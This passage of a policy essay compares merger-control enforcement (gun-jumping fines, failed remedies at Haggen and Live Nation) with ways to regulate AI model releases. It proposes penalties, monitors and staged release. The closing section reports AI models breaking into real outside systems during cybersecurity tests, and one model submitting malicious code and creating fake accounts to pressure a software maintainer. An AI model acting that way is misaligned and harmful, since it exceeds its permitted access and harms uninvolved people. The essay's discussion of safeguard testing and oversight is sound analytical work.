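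EP ran short of oil in September and October 2021, when demand was recovering from the pandemic and supplies were tight nationwide. XCL made up the difference with oil from its own wells or bought elsewhere, and EP's customers began to contact XCL directly about their deliveries. In August, XCL told one customer to expect perhaps 500 fewer barrels a day in September.

The complaint mentions the high petrol prices Americans were paying at the time, but a shortfall that small could hardly have affected them. The harm more likely fell on refiners around Salt Lake City, which relied on waxy crude from the Uinta Basin. XCL and EP were two of only four significant producers in the basin, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), and for three months they acted largely as one company.

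The conduct in Texas is easier to judge. A Verdun employee found below-market prices in some of EP's contracts while reading documents that EP had supplied so that the buyers could value the company. Verdun told EP to raise those prices, and EP did. EP also sent the buyers' sales staff daily reports on its production and sales. If the deal had collapsed, Verdun would have gone back to competing with a company whose prices it had helped to set.

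The companies amended the contract on October 27, 2021, ending a 94-day violation. In January 2025 they agreed to pay $5,684,377, a US record for gun-jumping. XCL and Verdun owed half and EP the other half, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). Since Verdun owned EP by then, the buyers' side bore nearly all of the penalty.

Such cases are rare. BakerHostetler's *Rare FTC DOJ Joint Gun Jumping Action Results in Record Penalty* (2025) notes that the FTC had not taken part in one since 1999, although the DOJ had obtained $3.5 million from the venue operator Legends Hospitality in its own case a few months before the EP Energy action.

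### Altice's vetoes

Altice, a telecommunications group based in the Netherlands, agreed on December 9, 2014 to buy PT Portugal for €7.4 billion. It already owned two smaller Portuguese competitors. It notified the European Commission in February 2015, won clearance on April 20 by promising to sell both competitors, and closed the deal on June 2.

Three years later, in *Case M.7993* (2018), the European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early. The purchase agreement had given Altice a veto over PT Portugal's senior appointments, pricing and a wide range of contracts. The threshold at which a contract needed Altice's consent was low for a company with €2.5 billion in annual sales, so the veto covered a lot of ordinary business.

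Under EU law, a buyer has control once it can exercise decisive influence, so the vetoes could break the rules even if Altice never used them. Altice did use them. Before clearance, the seller sent it nine formal requests for consent, and PT Portugal asked it for guidance on matters the contract didn't cover. Altice told PT Portugal how to run a marketing campaign, according to Mondaq's *Commission Imposes Record €125 Million Fine on Altice for Gun Jumping*.

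PT Portugal also gave Altice's top managers confidential information, including weekly performance figures. Companies that need to share such data before closing usually set up a "clean team", a small group who don't run the competing business and promise to keep the data to themselves. Altice had no clean team for the purchase, and its managers hadn't signed a confidentiality agreement.

Altice argued that the vetoes were strictly necessary to preserve PT Portugal's value until closing. A buyer needs some protection, because a seller with a signed contract has little reason to look after the business. The Commission accepted that clauses that provide this protection are common and appropriate, and the EP Energy settlement expressly allows them. A buyer that can veto the sale of a company's network is protecting what it is paying for, but a veto over the company's ordinary prices mostly lets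 the buyer influence how a competitor behaves.

The Commission started asking questions after the press reported that Altice executives were visiting PT Portugal. It later demanded the complete mailboxes of several employees. Without those reports, it might never have investigated, since Altice had filed and was waiting for clearance like any other buyer.

The €124.5 million consisted of two equal fines, one for implementing the deal before notifying it and one for implementing it before clearance. Altice objected to paying twice for the same conduct. The EU courts upheld separate fines because notifying a deal and waiting for clearance are two duties with different purposes.

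In 2023, the Court of Justice cut Altice's fine for failing to notify in time from €62.25 million to €52,912,500, which brought the company's total fines down to about €115.2 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2023) explains that failure to notify happens at a single moment, whereas early implementation continues until the company stops it.

### KKR's altered documents

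A company can also file on time, wait the full period and still defeat the review by leaving out the documents that matter. The DOJ accused the private equity firm KKR of doing this in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), the DOJ alleged that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents for ten and failed to file at all for two. (Some deals fall into more than one group.)

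KKR denied wrongdoing and called the omissions minor and unintentional. On August 26, 2026, the DOJ announced that KKR had agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the HSR Act. The settlement takes effect only if a judge approves it after a public comment period. In a similar case in Europe, the Commission suspects KKR of giving misleading information about its 2024 purchase of NetCo, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

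The penalty may cost KKR nothing. KKR told investors that the settlement would have "no financial impact on the firm", in a statement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) reports that outside law firms would reimburse it. Having to reimburse clients gives law firms a strong reason to check their filings, which may be useful. But a company that expects someone else to pay has much less reason to be careful, so a law that relies on fines should also specify whether a company can pass them on.

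### Two penalty formulas

US law currently caps the penalty at $53,088 for each day of violation, according to the law firm Akerman. The cap normally rises with inflation, but it didn't in 2026. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a lapse in government funding left a gap in the price data used to calculate the increase. The EU instead caps a gun-jumping fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

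The maximum US penalty is $53,088 per day, regardless of the size of the deal or the company. A buyer that closes 30 days early risks a penalty of up to about $1.6 million, whether it paid $200 million or $20 billion. Altice had control for about 133 days before clearance, which at the current US rate would carry a maximum penalty of about $7.1 million for one violator.

The US formula is much tougher on long violations. When a filing is incomplete, the violation can continue for years after closing, until the company corrects it. The Department of Justice counted more than 10,000 days of violation across KKR's 16 deals, and *Justice Department Sues KKR* put the maximum penalty above $650 million. KKR paid far more than EP's buyers mainly because its violations lasted longer and it had more of them.

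| Case | Value of the deal or deals | Penalty | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP Energy | $1.445 billion | $5.7 million | 0.39% |
| Altice, original fine | €7.4 billion | €124.5 million | 1.7% |
| Altice, after appeal | €7.4 billion | €115.2 million | 1.6% |
| KKR, 16 deals | More than $24.7 billion | $250 million | About 1% |

The value of KKR's deals comes from Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case*.

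Regulators also tend to set penalties well below the maximum. If each of the three companies in the EP case counted as a separate violator, the most they could have owed at the daily rate then in force was 3 companies × 94 days × $51,744, or $14.6 million. They paid 39% of that, and the DOJ says it reduced the penalty partly because they agreed to settle. KKR's penalty was also a little under 40% of its maximum. Altice's original fines were 6% of the maximum, if the 10% ceiling is applied to its 2016 turnover of €20.8 billion, which gives about €2.1 billion.

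These percentages don't show whether the fines were high enough to deter anyone, because that depends on what the companies gained by closing early, which neither regulator published. But during the EP negotiations, XCL's executives wrote that the deposit they were offering "more than offsets potential damages from 60 days of delayed production". They were willing to pay for early control, so a fine of 0.39% of the purchase price would probably not have changed their minds.

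### The arithmetic of releasing early

Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million a day in profit from a new model, and the penalty for releasing it before clearance is $1 million a day, the ordinary maximum in the FRONTIER Act. If it releases the model 30 days early:

Gain: 30 × $10 million = $300 million

Penalty: 30 × $1 million = $30 million

Under the merger formula, the developer would pay a penalty of about $1.6 million and keep $270 million, more than 99% of the gain, even if the regulator were certain to catch it.

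To remove the incentive, the fine has to be at least as large as the gain. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% would equal the $300 million, and anything higher would make early release a losing bet. If the regulator might not notice, the fine has to be larger still. With a chance of detection *p*, the developer expects to pay *p* times the fine, so the fine must exceed the gain divided by *p*:

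| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $300 million gain | Share of $10 billion turnover | Equivalent daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | 3% | $10 million |
| 50% | $600 million | 6% | $20 million |
| 30% | $1 billion | 10% | $33 million |
| 10% | $3 billion | 30% | $100 million |

A ceiling of 10% therefore no longer deters the developer in this example once the chance of detection falls below 30%. For a young company, the ceiling can be too low even if detection is certain. If the same developer had a turnover of only $1 billion last year because its products are new, the ceiling would be $100 million, a third of the gain. An AI developer's sales can grow several times over in a year, so last year's turnover can be far below its current sales.

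Delay weakens the fine further. EP's buyers settled about three and a half years after they signed. If the developer can earn 8% a year on its money, a $300 million fine paid three and a half years after release costs it the equivalent of about $229 million on release day. The fine would have to be about $393 million to cancel the gain.

The example may overstate the gain, because some customers would have paid a month later. But a model has a short commercial life before a better one replaces it, so revenue lost to a month's delay is often never recovered, and being first may win customers who then stay. Developers also have reasons to obey that aren't included in the calculation, such as keeping government contracts and their customers' trust.

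Very high fines would also lead to needless filings, as harsh penalties seem to have done in Australia. A law could limit this by setting a low penalty for developers that promptly report their own mistakes, and reserving gain-based penalties for those that knew, or should have known, that they had to wait.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator could also order it offline instead of fining the developer. Suppose the law required two days offline for every day of early release. A developer that released 30 days early would lose 60 days of sales, worth $600 million in this example, and no court would have to estimate its profits. The penalty would rise automatically with the model's value. But customers would lose the service too, as they did when the government suspended Fable 5. The regulator could instead let the developer keep serving existing customers but make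 it hand over the income. Neither penalty would work for a model whose files are already public.

### What counts as early deployment

No penalty for early deployment will deter a developer that can get most of the benefit of a release without doing anything the law counts as deployment. Suppose the law counts only general release, and the developer opens a "research preview" to 2,000 paying companies 30 days before clearance. If the preview earns $4 million a day, the developer makes $120 million before clearance without breaking any rule.

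An AI law should therefore look at what people can do with the model, much as the Commission looked at what Altice could do with PT Portugal. A preview should count as deployment if outsiders can use the model for their own purposes, whether or not they pay and whatever the developer calls it. The violation should start when the developer opens access, even if nobody logs in right away. Access records would make a violation easier to prove than in Altice's case, where the Commission had to read managers' emails.

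Partner access is harder to classify because it can serve partly as a further test, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 did. But a bank that uses the model to run its payments is a customer, even if the contract describes it as a testing partner. The law could let outside testers have access before clearance if they only examine the model and report what they find. Anyone who wants to use it in their own business would need the regulator's permission, with a limit on the number of users.

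The same distinction could apply inside the company. Staff have to run a model to test it, so a ban on all internal use would make safety testing impossible. But if the model also writes the code for the developer's commercial products, the developer is already profiting from it. Most people wouldn't call that a release, so if lawmakers want the waiting period to cover it, they have to say so expressly. They would also have to define who counts as internal. Otherwise, a developer could give the model to thousands of contractors, or to a subsidiary that sells services to the public.

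Developers also need to know what they may safely do while they wait. Like merging companies, they should be free to prepare, for example by setting up servers, advertising the model and signing contracts that start after clearance.

Finally, the waiting period should start only once the developer has made a truthful filing. If a developer deletes a worrying test result and the regulator clears the model without seeing it, every day on the market should count as early deployment, as the DOJ treated KKR's closed deals. The chance of detection would be low, because a deleted result is harder for a regulator to notice than a public launch. Protecting whistleblowers would help most with this kind of violation. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary fine from $3 billion to $600 million.

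## After approval: Haggen, Live Nation and Instagram

Altice and the buyers of EP Energy both won clearance by agreeing to sell businesses, and regulators settle many worrying mergers this way. *Merger Remedies*, a 2016 conference talk by the Northeastern University economist Kwoka, reports that the share of DOJ merger investigations ending in a remedy rose from 35% to 60% over ten years. But a regulator has to accept a remedy before anyone can see whether it works, and some remedies have failed badly.

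### A chain of 18 supermarkets buys 146 more

In January 2015 the FTC allowed the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway to merge in a $9.2 billion deal. The agency expected the merger to harm competition in 130 local markets, so the companies agreed to sell 168 supermarkets, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cerberus Institutional Partners V, LP*, named after Albertsons' owner. Haggen, a small chain from Washington State, bought 146 of the supermarkets, or 87%.

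The purchase took Haggen from 18 supermarkets to 164, the American Bankruptcy Institute noted. According to Mass Market Retailers' *Albertsons, Safeway to divest 168 supers*, Haggen's workforce was expected to grow from 2,000 to 10,000. Haggen filed for bankruptcy in September 2015 and planned to close more than 100 of the supermarkets it had just bought.

Scott Moses, a banker, advised Haggen on its sale to a private equity firm and again after it collapsed. He gives some of the reasons for the collapse in Supermarket News' *Antitrust remedies juxtaposed*. Haggen was nearly bankrupt when the firm bought it, and most of its new supermarkets were more than 1,000 miles away, in Southern California, Arizona and Nevada. Moses had a reason to stress Haggen's weaknesses, because he was defending a later buyer by contrasting it with Haggen, but the numbers support his account.

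Haggen sued Albertsons for $1 billion, alleging that it had supplied misleading price and stock data during the handover, which Albertsons denied. The arrangement was risky whoever was right, because Haggen had to get that data from a company that would benefit if Haggen failed.

In November a bankruptcy court let Albertsons buy back 33 of the supermarkets, as PYMNTS's *Albertsons to Buy Back 33 Stores After Antitrust Misfire* reports. The FTC did not object. *Albertsons to Buy Back 33 Stores It Sold* (2015) quotes the agency's explanation that no other supermarket company wanted the stores and that customers were better off with an Albertsons than with an empty building. In 2016 Albertsons also bought the profitable core of Haggen, according to Northwest News Network. A town where all three chains had competed could therefore end up with one owner, which is worse than if the FTC had approved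 the merger with no remedy.

The FTC took care to examine Haggen's expertise, financing and business plan before approving it, but it relied on this one buyer for almost all the stores being sold. If any buyer had a 20% chance of failing, selling to one would mean a 20% chance of losing all 146 supermarkets. With five buyers of equal size that fail independently, the average loss would be the same, but the chance of all five failing would be 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. The surviving buyers could also bid for a failed buyer's stores. However, five suitable buyers may not exist.

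### What the FTC found when it checked its own work

The FTC (2017) studied all 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012, which affected 400 markets. The orders included 79 divestitures to 121 buyers. For 50 of the orders, staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales figures from almost as many. For another 15, mostly about local businesses such as supermarkets and clinics, they sent questionnaires to the buyers. For the remaining 24, all in the drug industry, they used information the agency already had. In the 50 case studies, staff counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years.

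Every buyer of an ongoing business succeeded, while buyers of selected assets succeeded about 70% of the time. An ongoing business might be a paint company with its factory, staff, brand and customers. Selected assets might be only the brand and the recipes, which leaves the buyer to find everything else. Conduct terms also succeeded in all four orders that dealt with mergers between a supplier and its customer, but four cases are too few to show much.

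The FTC called its process "generally effective", but *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, calculates that close to 20% of the orders in the case studies failed. It also points out that the study period excludes Haggen and another well-known failure, the car rental brand Advantage, which went bankrupt soon after the FTC made Hertz sell it.

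The FTC tightened its checks. Buyers now have to disclose where their money comes from and what they will do if sales fall short. Companies that want to sell only selected assets have to explain why they can't sell a whole business. The FTC also pays more attention to computer systems and other office functions, which had often taken longer to transfer than expected. It wants buyers to have direct access to staff and premises before they commit. The agency based these changes on the older cases and did not mention Haggen, but several address the problems Haggen had.

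Haggen's failure had a more visible effect when Kroger tried to buy Albertsons. Kroger offered to sell hundreds of supermarkets to C&S, the wholesaler Moses was defending, which ran only a few of its own. The FTC rejected the plan, and Bloomberg Government's *Kroger-Albertsons Competition Fix Rejected by Skeptical FTC* describes how that failure influenced the agency's view. A federal judge blocked the merger in December 2024.

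### Did prices rise anyway?

Interviews and sales figures can show that a buyer survived, but customers care more about what they pay. Kwoka therefore collected about 50 studies that compared price changes after a merger with those of similar products the merger didn't affect. A merger with a fully effective remedy should not raise prices. Kwoka found average price increases of 7.1% after mergers with divestitures and 16% after mergers with conduct terms.

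Kwoka's explanation is that after a divestiture, the new owner makes more money by competing, so the regulator doesn't have to supervise it. A conduct term requires the merged company to act against its own interest, such as by supplying a rival on fair terms, and Kwoka expects the company to look for ways around the term.

In *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, FTC economists Vita and Osinski attacked the statistics. After Kwoka replied, Vita pointed out in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018) that the averages came from only six mergers with divestitures and four with conduct terms. With four cases, one outlier can greatly change the average. If three mergers raise prices by 4% and the fourth by 52%, the average is 16%. Kwoka had also conceded that three of the cases did not belong in the sample. Removing one of them lowered the average for divestitures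 from 7.0% to 5.6%.

Vita also objected that Kwoka gave rough and precise estimates equal weight. Suppose one study finds a price increase of 20% with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 11%. The usual method divides each estimate by the square of its standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

(20/10² + 2/1²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/1²) = 2.2 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 2.2%

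Vita worked for the agency that Kwoka was criticising, but these objections are sound. Kwoka's own slides also include a result that favours remedies. In a similar study of 27 European mergers, prices rose by 5.1% after mergers that regulators cleared outright and by only 0.6% after those with a remedy.

So we can't tell from the price studies how much worse conduct terms are than divestitures. The argument about incentives is more persuasive, and one of the mergers Kwoka names as an example has since provided 16 years of evidence on it.

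### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

In January 2010 the DOJ approved the merger of Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States, with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. Live Nation had recently begun selling tickets itself, so the merger removed a new competitor. To replace that competitor, the DOJ required Ticketmaster to license its software to another promoter, AEG, and sell a smaller ticketing business.

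The merger also gave one company control of both the tickets and many of the tours. If a venue chose a different ticket seller, Live Nation could send its concerts elsewhere. To address this, the DOJ had Live Nation promise not to retaliate, or threaten to retaliate, against venues that used another ticket seller. A court recorded the promise in a ten-year order called a consent decree.

This promise is hard to enforce because promoters choose venues for many reasons, so a venue that loses a tour can seldom prove why. Live Nation may not have to threaten anyone. Suppose an arena earns $200,000 from each Live Nation concert, and a rival ticket seller offers it an extra $500,000 a year. If the arena's managers think they would lose three concerts a year by switching, worth $600,000, they will stay with Ticketmaster. SeatGeek, a competing ticket seller, offered venues "retaliation insurance"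 against this risk, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026).

In December 2019 the DOJ accused Live Nation of repeatedly breaking its promise by threatening venues and punishing some that had switched. Live Nation denied this but agreed to revise the decree and extend it by five and a half years, to the end of 2025. The new version banned threats more explicitly, added an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million for each violation. Live Nation's revenue in 2019 was about $11.5 billion.

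The DOJ evidently decided that this wasn't enough. In May 2024, with the decree and the monitor still in place, the DOJ and a coalition of states sued to separate the two companies. The trial began in March 2026. A week later the DOJ settled and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster, but most of the states continued the case.

On April 15 the jury found for the states on every core federal antitrust claim. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, reports that the jury found illegal monopolies in ticketing for major concert venues and in large amphitheatres, and an average overcharge of $1.72 per ticket, which the law triples to $5.16. Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states proved no economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*.

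The DOJ's settlement again relies mostly on conduct terms. It would extend the ban on retaliation for another eight years, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, and cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% in Live Nation's own amphitheatres. Outside promoters could sell up to half their tickets there through competing platforms. The structural part is small and would require Live Nation to sell 13 venues.

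AEG, which competes with Live Nation, estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held each year at major venues, and that the settlement would open only about 170 more to rivals. According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, the DOJ replies that its terms would help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. The DOJ is probably right about the timing, because the states' trial on remedies could start in February 2027 and appeals could delay a breakup into 2028, 18 years after the merger.

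A judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest before it becomes final, and had not done so by November 24. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reports that the states have asked to see how the DOJ negotiated the settlement. In October Live Nation disclosed contacts with the White House before the deal, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive.

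Ticketmaster already dominated ticketing in 2010, so the verdict doesn't prove that the merger created these monopolies. But the decree was supposed to stop Live Nation from using concerts to protect Ticketmaster, and by the DOJ's own account it failed for most of its first ten years.

### Monitors and notice clauses

Regulators often appoint an outside monitor, which the EU calls a monitoring trustee, to check that a company complies with a remedy. The company usually proposes and pays the monitor, but the regulator approves the choice and receives the reports. When a company has to sell a business, the monitor checks that the company keeps the business healthy until the sale and hands over everything it promised. In the EU, a divestiture trustee can take over the sale if the company misses its deadline.

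A monitor sees only part of what happens and needs other people to report problems. The FTC began appointing monitors more often after a 1999 study, which also found that buyers seldom told the agency when a handover was going wrong. The 2017 study found the same reluctance. A buyer may still need the seller's computer systems or supplies for months and won't want to antagonise it. Venues that depended on Live Nation's concerts had a similar reason to keep quiet.

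Regulators can also make a company report its future deals, even those below the notification threshold. In 2021 DaVita, a large dialysis chain, wanted to buy 18 clinics from the University of Utah. The FTC made it sell three of them and, for ten years, get approval before buying any other dialysis clinic in Utah, whatever the price. Other orders require only prior notice, which gives the agency information and some time, but it must still sue to block a deal. Either requirement closes the gap that Wollmann found in dialysis, though only for companies that the FTC has already investigated.

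### Instagram, eight years later

When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012, the photo-sharing company had 13 employees and no revenue. The FTC investigated for several months and closed the case that August without asking for any remedy. In December 2020 it sued Facebook, now called Meta, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and later WhatsApp. The complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

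The 2012 clearance didn't bar the suit. The FTC lost because it had sued under a provision that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Judge James Boasberg, who dismissed the case in November 2025 after a trial, read the present tense to mean that the FTC had to prove Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, not just in the past.

Whether Meta had a monopoly depended on which companies it competes with. The FTC argued that people use Facebook and Instagram to keep up with friends and family, and that TikTok and YouTube don't offer this. Suppose Americans spend 100 million hours a day on apps for friends and family, 80 million of them on Meta's. Meta's share is then 80%. If they spend another 120 million hours on TikTok and YouTube, and those count as competitors, Meta's share falls to 80 ÷ 220, or 36%.

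Boasberg decided that they do count. Facebook and Instagram now mostly show videos from strangers, much as TikTok does. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, people spent more time on Meta's apps. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

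The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still urging the court to revive the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports. According to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*, the US Chamber of Commerce and others have backed Meta, partly because they object to how the FTC interprets the law that lets it sue.

There is a good argument for looking at the present market, since breaking up a company is costly and customers gain little from it if new competitors have already solved the problem. But this also means that a buyer benefits the longer a regulator waits. TikTok did not launch in the United States until 2018, so an FTC suit in 2015 might have succeeded under the same test. Boasberg did not have to decide whether customers would have been better off with an independent Instagram, and by 2025 it was very hard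 to know. Instagram might have become a serious rival to Facebook, or it might have needed Facebook's money and engineers to grow as it did.

### Approving an AI model with conditions

A regulator could approve an AI model on condition that the developer blocks dangerous requests, restricts who can use it or releases it in stages. These are conduct promises, and they can cost the developer money. For example, the safeguards Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on the market also blocked more harmless requests.

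Suppose a classifier checks 10 million harmless programming requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 50,000. The developer could loosen it to wrongly block only 10,000, but the share of attacks that get through would rise from 1% to 5%. Customers would notice the improvement immediately, but probably nobody outside the company would notice the extra attacks. A developer could make this change without intending to break its promise.

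The condition should therefore specify a result that an outsider can measure, such as blocking at least 99% of the attacks in a secret test. If a monitor tries 1,000 attacks, about 10 would get through at 99%, compared with about 50 after the change, so the difference would be obvious. The monitor would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the safeguards, and keep adding new attacks. The regulator should choose the monitor and pay it from a fee on developers, so that the monitor doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

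Complaints would help regulators less with AI systems than they do in merger control. Venues wanted Live Nation's conduct to stop, but a criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards doesn't want the weakness fixed. Outside researchers may report it, as Amazon's did with Fable 5, but a regulator shouldn't rely on them to do so.

Kwoka thinks conduct remedies work better when the product is simple and standardised, there are outside monitors, and the technology changes slowly. An AI law can provide the monitors, but a general-purpose model is not a simple product and the technology changes quickly, so ten-year conditions like Live Nation's would make little sense. The regulator could instead set conditions that expire after a year unless it renews them, and require the developer to give notice before weakening a safeguard or connecting the model to a powerful new tool.

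In *Fix It or Forget It*, Kwoka and Waller propose that merger agencies stop negotiating remedies and consider only the structural changes that companies have made or committed to before they file. This would work well for AI safeguards. If the developer has to finish them before filing, the regulator can test them instead of guessing whether promised ones will work.

Restricted access and staged release can't be finished in advance, but a staged release can be stopped early, unlike Haggen's expansion. A developer might give a model to 100 organisations for a month, then to 10,000, and then to everyone. Each step should depend on the results of the last one, such as how many attacks got past the safeguards. If the next stage starts automatically on a fixed date, the regulator may not have time to act on the problems it learns about.

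A regulator can accept more risk with a model that runs on the developer's servers than with a merger, because the developer can withdraw the model within hours if a safeguard fails. Withdrawing the model won't recover data that attackers have already stolen, though. The regulator could require the developer to keep an older, safer version available so that customers don't suddenly lose service.

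Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run a copy), nobody can recall them, and people who download them can remove the safeguards with a little more training. The developer therefore has to meet any condition before publication. A law could require it to offer the model through its own servers for six months first, and allow publication only if no serious danger emerged in that time. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for open models, so the rule should apply only to models whose abilities go well beyond those of the open models already available.

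An AI law should also let the regulator reopen a clearance because a model is dangerous now, without proving that the original decision was wrong. Judging by present conditions makes more sense for AI than it did for Instagram, since the purpose is to prevent the next attack. This standard would also protect developers. If anyone can download an equally capable model two years later, the regulator should lift conditions that no longer make anyone safer.

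## How AI agents change after release, and can do harm before it

A regulator that can reopen a clearance needs to know when to do so. This is hard with an AI agent, because the developer and its customers can change the agent's tools, permissions and surrounding software without changing the model's weights, and often without having to tell anyone.

### More ability from the same model

The software around a model is called scaffolding. It repeatedly shows the model the current state of the task, carries out the action the model chooses, and shows it the result, as in the agents tested for *PostTrainBench* (2026). A developer can improve the scaffolding without retraining the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys such methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged. It also covers agents that write new tools for themselves, so an agent can gain an ability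 that its developer did not decide to add.

Tools alone can greatly improve a model's performance. In November 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K2 Thinking model scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with tools such as web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Some of that gain comes from looking up answers, which an attacker can also do.

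A user can also pay for more computation per answer. When Moonshot ran eight attempts at once and combined them, the score rose again, to 51.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports a similar gain in programming. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 80.2% when it made several attempts and another model picked the best.

Extra attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one worked, as it is in hacking. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

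1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

An evaluator who allowed one attempt would report a 20% success rate. An attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 20%.

Agents can also work together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several others. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test. It also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain probably came from the extra computation.

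Scaffolding may matter less as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared elaborate scaffolding, which searches through many possible solutions, with a plain version in which the model works through a task in a single session. The elaborate scaffolding helped weaker models, but stronger ones did as well or better with the plain version. The suggested reason is that developers now train models to plan, recover from mistakes and decide when to stop, which scaffolding used to do for them.

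This is reassuring about the most advanced models, whose developers will have achieved much of the gain before a regulator sees them. It is less reassuring about weaker models, because they fall below the compute thresholds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also does not establish how much more agents could gain from better tools or extra computation, so a regulator can't yet predict either.

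### What customers can change

A customer can fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further for a particular purpose. *PostTrainBench* measured how well AI agents can do this without human help. Each agent got a small model, a test to improve on and ten hours with one high-end chip. On one test of whether a model can operate software correctly, an OpenAI agent raised Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%. Across all the tests, the agents did much worse than the models' developers. So an outsider with little money can sometimes make a model better at one thing than its developer did, though perhaps not at everything.

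Customers also decide what an agent may do without asking. When they allow it more, its mistakes can do more harm, even though the model is no more capable. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. A review at launch would have missed how much more freedom users gave the agent once they trusted it.

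Finally, safeguards can weaken. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of a large set of attempts to get dangerous answers from a model succeeded without the classifiers, while 4.4% succeeded when the same model had them. A routine update that broke the classifiers could therefore make the model much more dangerous without changing its weights.

### What the gains are worth in training compute

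These gains are hard to compare because each study uses a different test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a tool raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the compute would have, the gain is five. Most of the improvements surveyed had gains above five, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

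*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a more recent figure, an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements add a factor of three each year. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the American threshold. After ten months of improvements at that rate, it would perform like a model trained with:

4 × 10^25 × 3^(10/12) ≈ 10^26 operations

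The law would still count it as a 4 × 10^25 model, plus any compute the developer had spent on further training. The factor of three is a rough guess, and progress is unlikely to be the same for every task. But even a factor of two would take the model to the threshold in about 16 months.

Developers could allow for this by testing a model with better tools than they plan to release it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published frameworks on how well they do this, and gave one developer 25%. That developer had promised to test its models with the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. This is better than testing the model alone, but an attacker may use better tools that come out after the test.

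### Harm during testing

A notification duty that starts at deployment can also come too late. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases, a risk that was hypothetical until recently, and such incidents will probably become more frequent as models improve.

Several developers had incidents of this kind in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it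 found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so mistaking reality for an exercise doesn't fully explain the incident.

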